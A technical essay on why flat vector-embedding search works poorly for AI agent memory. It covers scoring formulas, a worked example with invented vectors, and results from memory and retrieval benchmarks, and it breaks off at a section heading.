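# Limits of Flat Vector-Embedding Retrieval for Agent Memory

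## How agents store and search memories as vectors

Here, an AI agent is a program that lets a language model work through a task over many steps, often with tools such as web search. The agent's memory is the set of records it keeps outside the model and consults in later tasks or conversations. One common and simple kind of memory turns each record into a list of numbers (a vector) and keeps all the vectors in one unordered store. To answer a new question, the agent turns the question into a vector too and fetches the records whose vectors are nearest to it.

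Critics say this design works poorly when the question and the record differ in generality, returns records that only resemble the question, and doesn't show why a record was chosen. Many developers have responded with constructed memories, in which a language model first rewrites the history into facts, summaries, trees or graphs. Researchers disagree about whether this rewriting helps. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six such systems with plain search over the original conversations, and none beat the best plain search.

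### Why the memory sits outside the model

Developers cannot update a model's parameters quickly enough to record that one user moved house on Tuesday. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) start their survey, *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, from this limitation. Information about that user therefore has to be in the prompt, the text the model reads before answering. The prompt cannot be longer than the context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). In *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that agents need memory because long tasks exceed that window.

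Even when a whole chat history fits in the prompt, a model can answer less accurately than when it gets only the relevant parts. In *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o questions about past chats. It answered 87.0% correctly when given only the sessions with the evidence, and 60.6% when given the whole history of about 115,000 tokens. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues found a much wider gap on the same questions, with 22.2% correct with the history in the prompt and 78.0% with ten retrieved messages. They used a fairly small open model and cut each history to its latest 100,000 tokens, so a stronger model would probably lose less.

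Hu and colleagues describe every agent memory in terms of three operations. Formation turns new experience into candidate entries, evolution merges, corrects or discards entries, and retrieval picks what the model will see. A plain vector memory does almost no formation or evolution. It appends each new message and doesn't revise it later, so how well it works depends almost entirely on retrieval.

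### One entry's path through the pipeline

Suppose a user writes to an assistant in January: "Help me email the airline about Friday's flight. I'll need a meal without peanuts, I'm allergic." The request is about a flight, and the allergy comes up in passing.

The system first splits the conversation into entries. An entry can be a single message, a message with its reply, or a whole session. This choice can affect accuracy. With the same encoder and number of results, Zhou and colleagues got 78.0% of answers right when each message was its own entry and 63.8% when each entry was a message with its reply.

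A trained model called an encoder then converts the entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that has the same length whether the text has three words or three hundred. *Complement Lexical Retrieval Model with Semantic Residual Embeddings* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical design, in which the model computes one vector per token and averages them, so a single vector represents both the peanuts and the airline.

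The system stores that vector with an identifier, some metadata such as the date, and the original text. Taipalus (2023) calls the stored text the payload in *Vector database management systems*, a review of databases built to store and search vectors. The search compares vectors, and the model later reads the payload.

When the user asks months later what to cook, the encoder turns the question into a vector of the same length. The system scores every entry against it and returns the k highest-scoring entries, a method called top-k retrieval. Zhou and colleagues tried values of k from 3 to 20, and also budgets of 200 to 2,000 tokens, which are fairer when some entries are much longer than others. The system then pastes the text of the retrieved entries into the prompt next to the question, often in order of date, and the language model writes its answer. In the chatbot design that Taipalus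 outlines, the system also stores the new question and its answer, so the store grows with every exchange.

### Scores, and what makes an index flat

Two formulas account for most of the scoring. For a question vector q and an entry vector d, each with n numbers, the inner product is

q · d = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

and the cosine similarity divides it by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖), where ‖q‖ = √(q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²)

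Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The inner product also depends on their lengths. Many systems scale every embedding to length 1, which makes the two scores equal.

An index is flat when it has no hierarchy or links and the search scores every entry separately against the question. Adding or removing one entry therefore doesn't change another's score. Most designs of the early 2020s worked like this. Of the seven published systems whose search method Wu and colleagues could classify, four used flat search and one more could use it.

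A flat store can have a layered index. Large databases rarely compute every score, because that takes too long. They use shortcuts such as Hierarchical Navigable Small World, a layered graph that leads the search quickly to entries near the question, with some loss of accuracy. Its layers carry no meaning (nothing in them places "diet" above "peanuts"), and the search approximates the list that scoring every entry would produce. A tree can also be searched as if it were flat. Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Order Matters for Agentic Memory*, point to two tree-shaped memories, RAPTOR and MemTree, whose search ignores the branches and treats all nodes as independent candidates.

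### How training decides what counts as similar

Nobody writes down what the numbers in an embedding should mean. Developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as search queries and passages that answer them, and adjust the encoder until each query scores higher with its own passage than with others. Gao and colleagues trained on half a million such pairs. For a query q, a relevant passage d⁺ and an irrelevant one d⁻, the usual penalty is

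max(0, m − q · d⁺ + q · d⁻)

which falls to zero once the relevant passage leads by the margin m. Training lowers the sum of these penalties over all the pairs.

Two texts therefore count as similar if they are related in the way the training pairs were. Training on questions and answers brings a question close to its answers, while training on paraphrases brings together sentences that mean the same thing. If the training data never paired a question about dinner with a remark about an allergy, training does nothing in particular to bring their vectors together. This problem is separate from any limit on what a vector of a given size can represent.

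### A worked search

The memory below and its vectors are invented. Each vector has three numbers, which stand roughly for food, for health and exercise, and for places and travel. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and people can rarely say what each one stands for. The question, "What could I cook for dinner tonight?", has the vector (6, 2, 3).

| Entry | Date | Message | Vector | Inner product | Cosine |
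|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 January | "Help me email the airline about Friday's flight. I'll need a meal without peanuts, I'm allergic." | (2, 3, 6) | 36 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 20 January | "I joined Northside Gym today, on a yearly membership." | (1, 8, 4) | 34 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 2 February | "I've given up meat." | (8, 4, 1) | 59 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 15 February | "My address is 14 Mill Lane." | (0, 0, 5) | 15 | 0.43 |
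| 5 | 3 March | "My sister loved the satay at the noodle bar by the station." | (3, 0, 4) | 30 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 8 April | "I've cancelled Northside, it was too far to go." | (0, 4, 3) | 17 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 1 May | "We've moved. Post should go to 9 Harbour Street now." | (0, 0, 4) | 12 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 10 May | "Which pan is best for an omelette?" | (8, 1, 4) | 62 | 0.98 |

For entry 1, the inner product is 6×2 + 2×3 + 3×6 = 36. The question's vector has length √(36 + 4 + 9) = 7, and the entry's vector also has length 7, so the cosine is 36/49, or about 0.73.

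With k = 3 and cosine scores, the search returns the memories about the omelette pan, giving up meat and the sister's satay. The allergy ranks fourth, so it never reaches the prompt. An assistant given only those three memories could reasonably suggest tofu in peanut sauce. Ranking by inner product would have put the allergy third, but only because its vector is longer than the satay's, and that difference in length has nothing to do with peanuts. The vectors were made up to produce this failure, so the example shows how the arithmetic works but is not evidence of how often real searches fail.

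### Three other ways to score an entry

Lexical search counts shared words and needs no encoder. Its standard formula, BM25, adds up a contribution from every word t that occurs in both the query and the entry:

BM25(q, d) = Σ w(t) · tf(t, d) / (tf(t, d) + k₁ · ((1 − b) + b · |d| / L))

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in the entry, |d| is the entry's length, and L is the average length. The weight w(t) is higher for rarer words. The constant k₁ controls how quickly repetitions stop adding to the score, and b controls how much long entries lose in score. The dinner question shares only words like "I" and "for" with the eight entries, so BM25 would help little with it. A search for "peanuts" would rank the allergy entry first.

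Multi-vector retrieval keeps one vector per token instead of averaging them. It takes each token of the query, finds the token in the entry that matches it best, and adds up those best matches:

score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

The word "dinner" can now match "meal" in entry 1 without the airline weakening the match. The store is much larger, though, because an entry that used to need one vector now needs dozens.

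A reranker is a slower model that reads the query and a candidate entry together and gives the candidate a new score. Running it over a whole collection would take too long, so a faster search picks the candidates first. Gao and colleagues report that reranking BM25's first 1,000 passages raised the score on one set of web queries from 0.191 to 0.345, on a scale where 1 means that a relevant passage always comes first. But a reranker can only reorder the candidates it receives. If the first search returns only three entries from the invented memory, the allergy entry is not among them, and the reranker cannot recover it.

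### Measuring a search

An entry is relevant if it helps to answer the question, whether or not the two are similar. For the dinner question, entries 1 and 3 are relevant. Recall@k is the share of all relevant entries that appear in the first k results, and precision@k is the share of the first k results that are relevant. Ranking the example entries by cosine similarity gives a recall@3 of 1/2 and a precision@3 of 1/3. At k = 4, recall rises to 1 and precision to 1/2.

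A larger k can never lower recall, and it often raises it. On histories of about 1.5 million tokens, Wu and colleagues measured a recall of 0.582 with five results and 0.692 with ten. But the extra text can make some models' answers worse. GPT-4o kept improving with more than 20,000 retrieved tokens, while the small model Llama 3.1 8B got sharply worse beyond 3,000. Because higher recall can come with worse answers, figures for recall and answer accuracy are not interchangeable.

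Most of the evidence on agent memory comes from three benchmarks. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a set of long dialogues between pairs of invented characters. The version Liu and colleagues use has 10 dialogues and 1,986 questions. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) leaves out the adversarial questions, as is common, and scores the other 1,540. The dialogues average 16,000 tokens, according to *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026), so a whole dialogue fits easily in a modern model's prompt.

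LongMemEval, from Wu and colleagues, has 500 questions, each with its own chat history of about 115,000 tokens in the short version (LongMemEval-S) and 1.5 million in the long one. Its users tend to reveal facts in passing, such as mentioning that they have bought a car while asking about car insurance. The allergy in entry 1 copies this pattern.

In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) generated 100 conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens and 2,000 questions for the BEAM benchmark. The questions cover ten abilities, including summarising, ordering events and noticing contradictions. Zhou and colleagues use BEAM-100K, a subset with 20 conversations and 400 questions.

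### The three complaints and the works cited for them

*Decentralizing AI Memory* (Helmi, April 2025) sets out the three complaints together and proposes SHIMI, a memory structured as a tree of concepts. Helmi argues that a flat store has no hierarchy, which makes it hard to model how concepts relate (abstraction); that embedding search may return items that are "lexically similar but semantically irrelevant" (semantic drift); and that vector search is a black box that gives no justification a person could follow (opacity). A fourth complaint, about reliance on a central index, concerns networks of agents more than search quality. Each complaint has one citation, and the cited works support the complaints less than a reader would assume.

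On abstraction, Helmi cites a review by Taipalus that contains no experiments. The review lists open problems such as the trade-off between speed and accuracy, the growing size and sparsity of vectors, and immature software, but it does not list missing hierarchy. Taipalus also notes that people cannot read high-dimensional vectors, but this concerns opacity rather than abstraction.

Helmi cites Gao and colleagues for semantic drift, but they use a very similar phrase to describe the mistakes of BM25. They collected passages that shared words with a query without answering it, and trained their encoder to tell these from relevant passages. The encoder made a different kind of error, retrieving passages on a related topic that did not answer the query. For a query about the daily life of Thai people, it returned a passage on walking, bathing and dressing. They show three such cases but do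 not report how often they occur. Tested without BM25, the encoder ranked relevant passages higher than BM25 did on one set of queries, but on another it found only 58.4% of them within the first 1,000 results, compared with 73.8% for BM25. This is evidence that embeddings alone can fall short, but it comes from web passages, and the errors shown come from related topics rather than the shared words that Helmi describes.

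Helmi's paper supports the complaint about opacity by citing *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017). That study approximates a classifier with short if-then rules and tests the method on health records of about 33,000 people, whom the classifier had labelled as depressed or healthy. It does not cover search. The only measurements in Helmi's paper that bear on the three complaints therefore come from its own comparison of SHIMI with a vector baseline on 20 queries.

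## Abstraction and the gap between general questions and specific memories

Helmi's first complaint, that a flat store cannot model how concepts relate, covers several problems. A question can be broader than the memory that answers it, narrower than that memory, or about another subject. Researchers have tested these cases separately and got very different results.

### Four relations between a question and a memory

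Here are four questions for the invented memory of eight messages, with the messages that a good search would find.

| Relation | Question | Messages to find | What links them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind and a broader kind | "Which subscriptions am I paying for?" | Joining the gym (2), cancelling it (6) | A gym membership is a kind of subscription |
| A description and an instance | "When did I change my diet?" | Giving up meat (3) | Giving up meat is a change of diet |
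| Implication | "What could I cook for dinner tonight?" | The peanut allergy (1) | Some recipes contain peanuts |
| A pattern | "What has changed in my life this year?" | The gym, the diet, the cancellation, the move (2, 3, 6, 7) | Only the four together give the answer |

Kinds are concepts ordered from narrow to broad, such as cat, carnivore and animal. A description applies to a whole text, and one text can have many descriptions. Implication can connect two things even when neither is more general than the other. A peanut allergy is not a kind or an example of dinner, and only knowledge about food connects the two. A pattern is not stored as its own entry, and a search with k = 3 can return at most three of the four messages that show it.

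Lexical search does badly even on the subscriptions question. The message about omelette pans shares "which" and "for" with the question, and no other message contains either word, so BM25 would rank the pan message first. An encoder would probably do better, since people write about memberships and subscriptions in similar ways. The dinner question is harder, and in the invented example the allergy message ranked fourth.

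An agent needs to match questions to memories that are more specific or more general than the question. For example, the message "I've given up meat" answers both "When did I change my diet?", which is broader than the message, and "Is the chicken ramen all right for me?", which is narrower.

### The argument from symmetry

One argument, if it worked, would rule out similarity search for abstraction altogether:

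1. Abstraction runs one way. Every gym membership is a subscription, but not every subscription is a gym membership.
2. Similarity runs both ways. The cosine of two vectors is the same whichever text is the question.
3. To capture abstraction, a search has to accept a pair of texts in one order and reject it in the other.
4. Therefore a search by similarity cannot capture abstraction.

The first two premises are true, but the third is weaker than it looks because top-k retrieval ranks the entries separately for each query. Suppose a search should return everything more general than the query, and "kid's sandals" and "sandals" have a similarity of 0.8. The query "kid's sandals" should return "sandals", but the query "sandals" should not return "kid's sandals". No fixed cut-off can achieve both, since the similarity is the same in both directions, but a ranking can. If "sandals" and "footwear"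 have a similarity of 0.9, the query "sandals" ranks "footwear" above "kid's sandals", and the results are correct as long as the list stops after "footwear".

The conclusion also assumes that a text has the same vector as a question and as an entry. Many systems train two encoders, one for questions (f_q) and one for entries (f_d). For two texts a and b, the two orders then have different scores:

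f_q(a) · f_d(b) and f_q(b) · f_d(a)

These need not be equal, so the argument fails for any system with separate encoders. Suitable vectors may still not exist, or training may not find them.

### Broader kinds: what the geometry allows and what training finds

*Hierarchical Retrieval* (You, Jayaram and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google, examines both possibilities. It starts with online advertising, where a keyword should match any search more specific than itself. The search "kid's sandals" should match the keywords "sandals" and "kid's shoes", so both keyword vectors apparently have to lie close to that query, and therefore close to each other. But "kid's running shoes" should match only "kid's shoes", so the same two vectors have to lie far apart.

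The way out is that two vectors can both score well with a query without being close to each other. Give each keyword its own axis:

- "kid's sandals" = (1, 0, 0)
- "sandals" = (0, 1, 0)
- "kid's shoes" = (0, 0, 1)

The vector for a query is the sum of the vectors for the keywords it should match. The query "kid's sandals" becomes (1, 1, 1) and scores 1 with all three keywords. The query "sandals" becomes (0, 1, 0), which scores 1 with the keyword "sandals" and 0 with the keyword "kid's sandals". The match is therefore one-way, which the argument from symmetry was supposed to rule out.

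One axis per document would be far too many for a real store. You and colleagues replace the axes with random directions, which in a space of many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another. They prove that if there are m documents and no query has more than s relevant ones, then vectors exist for which every relevant document scores at least r + ε and every other document at most r − ε, for some threshold r. The number of dimensions this takes is of the order

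max(s log m, (log m) / ε²)

For a fixed margin ε, the dimension grows as s log m. Going from a thousand documents to a million only doubles log m. In a regular tree, s is the number of levels, which grows as log m, so the dimension grows as (log m)².

The theorem shows that good vectors exist but not that training will find them. To test this, You and colleagues used WordNet, a database that links English words to broader ones, such as "cat" to "feline" and "carnivore". They used its 82,115 noun entries as both queries and documents. A document counted as relevant if it was the query itself or a broader entry up to eight steps above it. They trained on 10 million matching pairs. Recall is the share of test pairs whose document ranks in the top k results, where k is the number of relevant documents for that query.

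| Steps from query to document | Ordinary training | Two-stage training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 93.9% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 86.9% | 91.6% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 92.6% |
| 6 | 36.1% | 90.9% |
| 8 | 19.4% | 75.7% |
| All pairs | 71.4% | 92.3% |

These figures are for 64-dimensional vectors. With ordinary training, the more general the document, the more often the search misses it. Fewer dimensions make this worse, and with 16, recall at eight steps is 1.0%. But 64 dimensions are evidently enough to do much better, because the two-stage recipe raises recall at eight steps to 75.7% with vectors of the same size.

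The recipe first trains on ordinary pairs, most of which are a few steps apart, then continues at a much lower learning rate on data weighted towards distant pairs. When You and colleagues instead mixed the two kinds of data from the start, recall at eight steps rose only to 36.6% at best, and recall for the word itself fell from 100% to 2.8% or less.

For agent memory, the main weakness of this experiment is that the encoders were lookup tables. Each word had two freely adjustable vectors, one as a query and one as a document, and no model read any text. A lookup table has no vector for a sentence it was not trained on, so it could not store a new message. You et al. also trained text encoders on Amazon shopping searches, and the two-stage recipe again beat joint training. In that data, however, the distant matches were substitute products rather than broader categories.

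The experiment also tested only specific queries, like the question about chicken ramen, against general documents. A general query such as "carnivore" has a great many relevant documents, which increases s and therefore the number of dimensions the theorem requires.

### Descriptions and their instances

Agents often need to find a specific message from a general description of it. *Description-Based Text Similarity* (Ravfogel, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2023) defines the relation between the two. A text D is an abstract description of a text T if D describes some of T's content but contains less information and is less specific than T. In one example, T is a long sentence about a cavalry patrol that rode into a town square during the Battle of Gettysburg and captured enemy soldiers carrying letters. One valid description is "The disruption of a communication exchange in a rural area", which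 leaves out the war.

Given a general description, encoders of the time tended to return other general statements instead of specific instances. For the query "an architect designing a building", Ravfogel and colleagues want a sentence about Frank Lloyd Wright and Fallingwater, but a sentence about what architects do for their clients is more similar to the query in the usual sense.

GPT-3 wrote five valid and five misleading descriptions for each of about 166,000 Wikipedia sentences. Two copies of an encoder were then trained, one for descriptions and one for sentences. For each of 201 test descriptions, crowdworkers saw the first five results the new encoder retrieved from 9.55 million other sentences, mixed with the first five from one of four existing encoders. On average, 3.89 of the new encoder's five results fitted the description, compared with 1.61 to 2.2 for the existing encoders.

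In a second test with deliberately misleading sentences, the new encoder put a valid sentence first for 85.4% of descriptions, compared with 73.6% for the best existing encoder, but it missed more of the valid sentences further down the ranking. It could also ignore part of a description. For example, a search for the debut novel of a French author returned French novels whether or not they were debuts. The test descriptions came from the same GPT-3 procedure as the training data, which probably also helped the new encoder.

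These results are three years old, and encoders have improved a great deal. The nearest current evidence comes from a harder test, *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026). Tchuindjo and colleagues call the relation that Ravfogel and colleagues studied a "shallower linguistic lens", since it matches "a change of career path" to a sentence about becoming a manager. Their five tasks depend on properties that a document shows but rarely states. They compared encoders with GPT-5.2, which read the query together with a large pool of candidates. They had added to this pool any relevant documents that the searches missed, so GPT-5.2's score measures whether a model can recognise a match, not whether a practical system could find it.

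The scores below are nDCG@10, which is 1 when the first ten results are in the best possible order and 0 when none of them is relevant. Google's Gemini-Embedding-2 was the best single-vector encoder on every task.

| Documents to find | Gemini-Embedding-2 | GPT-5.2 reading the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets that imply a given stance | 0.075 | 0.345 |
| Chats in which a model fails in a given way | 0.057 | 0.399 |
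| Maths problems that need the same proof idea | 0.149 | 0.273 |
| Passages by the same author on other topics | 0.164 | 0.515 |
| One hearing in Congress, from a vague recollection | 0.059 | 0.913 |

Models from the GPT-5 family helped label the tweets, chats and maths problems, which may favour GPT-5.2 on those tasks. That cannot explain the gap for authorship or the hearings, where the right answers were known in advance. The way the queries were written does put encoders at a disadvantage, though, because the model that wrote them was instructed to avoid the documents' distinctive words.

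Training for these relations helps, but unevenly. *OBLIQ-IR* (Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026), an encoder with 3 billion parameters, was trained on queries that a language model wrote about the hidden property of each document. On a slightly different version of the labels, it scored 0.151 on the tweets, where Gemini-Embedding-2 scored 0.068. On the maths problems it scored 0.140 to Gemini's 0.144, and needed a reranker to do better. The largest improvement from a single kind of training data was on authorship, where adding pairs of passages that a specialised model had judged similar in style raised the score from 0.096 to 0.211. Abdalla and colleagues drew their training documents from the benchmark's own collections and do not claim that the encoder would do as well on hidden properties absent from its training data.

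### Problems that share a method

Two problems can have a solution method in common and nothing else. An agent that has fixed a fault in one program would benefit from recalling the fix when the same type of fault appears in another. *BRIGHT*, a benchmark of 1,385 queries from question-and-answer sites, coding exercises and maths competitions, includes some cases like this. In its olympiad part, each query is a problem and the relevant documents are solved problems that use the same technique, while in a coding part they use the same algorithm.

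When BRIGHT appeared, the top encoder on the usual leaderboard scored 59.0 out of 100 (nDCG@10) there and 18.3 on BRIGHT. Single-vector encoders have since doubled that BRIGHT score. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) lists 38.1 for ReasonEmbed, and *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) lists 33.8 for BGE-Reasoner. Both models have 8 billion parameters. Training accounts for at least part of such gains. In *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (October 2026), Liu, Liang and colleagues trained existing encoders on fewer than 5,000 queries. Rewarding good rankings directly gave higher average scores on BRIGHT than the usual contrastive training on the same data.

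Scores on BRIGHT vary widely by task. *RICE-PO* (2026) reports an average of 37.2 for Diver, a system that also prompts a language model, with scores on the twelve tasks ranging from 16.8 to 60.0. Tchuindjo and colleagues compared their own benchmark with several older ones and found that only the olympiad part of BRIGHT had a comparable gap between what searches find and what a model can recognise. Overall progress on BRIGHT is therefore weak evidence of whether encoders can match problems by method.

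### Memories that matter only by implication

*Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is one of two benchmarks from 2026 that test whether a system can use what a conversation implies. It inserts short exchanges into the long LoCoMo dialogues and later asks questions whose best answer depends on them. In one example, a user preparing for an important exam says they want few distractions, and much later asks whether to start a new TV series. Li, Guo and colleagues removed any pair of exchange and question that BM25 or an encoder scored as similar. A language model then judged whether each answer respected the earlier remark.

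With five retrieved segments, GPT-4o's pass rate was 12.3% to 15.6%, depending on the encoder. With the whole dialogue in the prompt, its pass rate was still only 21.1%, and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the test, was 26.1%. The whole dialogue included the relevant remark, so failed retrieval cannot be the only cause of the low scores, and the models often didn't apply a remark they had been given.

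*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of failure. Its benchmark, InMind, has 125 tasks, each with a personal fact, a direct question about it, and an indirect request whose answer should take the fact into account. For example, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a recipe for macarons, which contain almond flour. The fact appears in the middle of a long chat history, with 38 more sessions before the question.

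When the prompt contained the fact, GPT-5-mini took it into account in 84.0% of its answers to the indirect requests. When the system had to retrieve the fact, the best result was 16.0%, from plain search with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Six more elaborate memory systems reached at most 14.4%. The same systems answered up to 100% of the direct questions, so the facts were still in the stores. The 16.0% overstates how much retrieval helped, because some answers were right without the fact. With a smaller encoder, the fact reached the prompt in only 0.8% of cases, but 9.6% of answers passed.

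It is less clear how far this applies to real conversations. Language models wrote 1,000 candidate tasks, with instructions not to name the fact in the indirect request. Li, Du and colleagues then discarded 700 because BM25 or a small encoder found an obvious match between fact and request. The benchmark therefore contains the cases where similarity is least likely to help, and the 700 discarded tasks suggest that many implied links can be partly detected from the wording. Text-embedding-3-large also dates from 2024, and the researchers did not test encoders trained for harder queries, such as those that lead on BRIGHT.

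Another test used no retrieval. GPT-5-mini kept a profile of the user in a text file of at most 200 lines, and the whole file was included in every prompt. This raised the score to 68.8%. A file of limited length will eventually fill up, and the system will then need a way to select which facts to keep.

In November 2026, part of the same team (Li, Zhang and colleagues) found in *Jetriever* that a better way of scoring entries closes most of the gap. They paired each indirect request with each of the 241 exchanges in the history, and Jev, a model adapted from a language model, estimated the probability that the exchange would help with the request. Jev ranked the right exchange first in 84.8% of tasks, compared with 1.6% for BM25 and none for a small encoder. With Jev's five top-ranked exchanges in the prompt, GPT-5-mini passed 76.0% of the tasks, compared with 84.0% when it was given the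 fact directly.

They argue that rewriting the question cannot achieve the same result. A user who asks about getting a cat may have mentioned an allergy, a lease, a travel schedule or lilies, which are poisonous to cats. A model that rewrites the question without seeing the memory would have to guess all of these. It could not list every possible link, but the stored messages are finite and can be checked one by one.

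World knowledge seems to explain why some models find the right exchange more often. On 20 of the tasks, a decision model built on a small encoder ranked the right exchange in the top 50 only six times, while Jev and Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model, each did so 18 times. Jev ranked it first in 17 tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 8. Reading every exchange cost about 0.8 cents per question, and that cost rises with the length of the history.

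This result bears directly on Helmi's complaint, because Jetriever keeps a flat store and replaces the comparison of vectors. The lack of structure is therefore not why plain vector search fails on memories that matter by implication.

### Writing the links in advance

Checking every entry for every question takes a lot of computation. *T-Mem* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the language model's knowledge when the system stores a memory. The paper distinguishes descriptive recall, where the question shares wording, names or dates with the memory, from associative recall, where only a cause or a situation connects them. In its example of associative recall, a user mentions a colleague's serious seafood allergy and a month later asks where to take the team for dinner.

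T-Mem divides a dialogue into scenes, each about one event, and extracts single facts from them. A language model then writes "triggers", short texts that anticipate how a later question might reach the memory. There are four kinds, illustrated here with invented triggers for the message about the airline meal:

- An entity trigger names a broader concept for a fact ("food allergy").
- A bridge trigger gives a situation in which the fact would matter ("planning a meal for this user").
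- A scene trigger describes the exchange itself ("asking for help with an email about a flight").
- A horizon trigger projects the exchange onto later situations ("eating away from home").

The search compares the question with the triggers as well as with the stored texts. If a trigger matches, the system passes its memory to the answering model, but not the trigger itself. Much of the matching still relies on embedding similarity, but "What could I cook for dinner tonight?" now has to resemble "planning a meal for this user" instead of a request to email an airline.

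T-Mem answers 80.26% of LoCoMo questions correctly, and 74.81% of the implied ones from LoCoMo-Plus. HyperMem, the strongest earlier system in the comparison, gets 77.01% and 48.63%. Removing the horizon triggers lowers T-Mem's score on LoCoMo-Plus to 62.34%, and removing the scene triggers as well lowers it to 52.62%. On LoCoMo, neither change lowers the score by half a percentage point, so a team that tuned its system on LoCoMo alone would have no reason to keep the triggers.

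The triggers explain only part of the lead. Without the scene and horizon triggers, T-Mem still scores far above the 21.1% that GPT-4o reached with the whole dialogue in its prompt, even though GPT-4o writes the answers in both cases. Perhaps a model is more likely to act on a remark when the prompt contains few others. Bridge triggers, the kind that fits the peanut allergy best, have barely been tested. Removing them together with the entity triggers lowered the score by a quarter of a point on LoCoMo-Plus, where the hidden remark is a short exchange rather than a single fact. InMind uses single facts, but it appeared a month after T-Mem, and T-Mem is not among the six systems that Li, Du and colleagues ran. Three of T-Mem's authors also worked on LoCoMo-Plus, which is another reason to test T-Mem on someone else's benchmark.

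Storing memories this way takes a lot of computation. For the ten LoCoMo dialogues, T-Mem made 9,689 calls to GPT-4.1-mini and used 15.6 million tokens, or about 1.6 million per dialogue. That is roughly a hundred times the length of the dialogue.

*Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) describes MemDream, a system that uses test questions to repair its memory store between conversations. In the paper's example, a severe nut allergy and a love of baking are stored in separate, unconnected entries. The system merges them into a new entry that lists ingredients to avoid in recipes, and the same test question then returns this entry first. This is only one worked example, and merging helps only with connections that a test question has brought up.

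Tchuindjo and colleagues measured how much is lost when a model describes documents before it knows the question. On their maths problems, one encoder scored 0.098 when it searched the plain texts and 0.138 when it searched descriptions that Claude Opus 5.5 had written without seeing any query. It scored 0.276 when it searched descriptions of the property that defined relevance. That last figure is an upper bound, because the benchmark's labels came from those descriptions. Describing the documents in advance recovered only about a quarter to a third of the possible gain.

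### Patterns spread over several entries

Answering "What has changed in my life this year?" requires the search to find four largely unrelated messages and the model to combine them. Alternatively, the memory system can store the pattern as its own entry. T-Mem does this on a small scale by extracting facts that depend on more than one scene. In one dialogue, a shop owner launches an advertising campaign in January and finds a wholesaler in February, and T-Mem stores the shop's expansion as a single fact linked to both scenes. Tree and graph memories go further by summarizing whole groups of entries.

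Whether a pattern is spread over several entries also depends on how the system divides the history. Tchuindjo and colleagues searched for, among other failures, chats in which a model receives a formatting instruction, breaks it several turns later and never corrects itself. Their test treated each whole chat as one document, so a single entry contained the failure, but no entry would contain it in a store that keeps every message separately. Larger entries can be harder to rank correctly, however. When Li, Zhang and colleagues had Jev score whole sessions, it ranked the right one first in 49.6% of tasks, compared with 84.8% when it scored single exchanges, even though there were only 47 sessions to choose from.

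## Semantic drift and memories that resemble the question without answering it

Top-k retrieval always returns k entries, so when it misses a relevant memory, it returns another entry instead. Helmi's second complaint, semantic drift, is about these replacements, some of which lead the model to a wrong answer.

### What "semantic drift" means

In this sense, semantic drift is the return of entries that resemble the question in wording or topic but do not bear on it. The phrase has at least four other uses:

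- Linguists use it for changes in a word's meaning over time. "Broadcast" once meant scattering seed by hand.
- It can mean the loss of detail and meaning when a model repeatedly summarises its own summaries.
- In web search, a query drifts when the system adds related words to it and ends up searching for something else.
- Vectors drift when a new encoder replaces the old one, and scores between old and new vectors stop making sense.

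All four involve a change of some kind. Helmi's complaint applies even when the question, the store and the encoder stay exactly the same.

### Six kinds of look-alike

The invented memory of eight messages contains a case of almost every kind.

| Kind | Question | Look-alike | Why it doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word, different meaning | "Can I eat this protein bar?" | The satay at the noodle bar (5) | A noodle bar is a place, and the peanut allergy (1) is what matters |
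| Negation | "Which meals with peanuts have I ordered?" | The airline meal (1) | The user wanted a meal without peanuts |
| Swapped roles | "What did the airline email me about?" | The airline email (1) | The user was writing to the airline |
| Wrong person or occasion | "Which restaurant dishes have I loved?" | The satay (5) | The user's sister loved it |
| Near-duplicates | "What could I cook for dinner tonight?" | Several questions about omelette pans (like 8) | They fill the list and push out the diet and the allergy |
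| Superseded fact | "Where should my parcel go?" | 14 Mill Lane (4) | The user has moved |

BM25 ignores word order, so it cannot detect swapped roles. It gives "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" the same score for any question. An encoder accounts for word order and can give the two sentences different vectors, but the vectors may still be very close because the sentences are otherwise almost the same. Negation poses a similar problem, since "without" is only one of the 16 words in the airline message.

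Near-duplicates can together fill the top k results and displace relevant entries. If the user asks about omelette pans twice more in almost the same words, three entries have a cosine of about 0.98 with the dinner question. With k = 3, retrieval returns only those three and omits the message about giving up meat, which has a cosine of 0.94. Recall@3 falls from 1/2 to 0, although no relevant entry's score has changed.

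A memory that resembles the question without answering it can still be useful. A careful assistant that sees the request for a meal without peanuts could point out that the user never ordered a meal with peanuts.

### A cancelled membership that ranks below the sign-up

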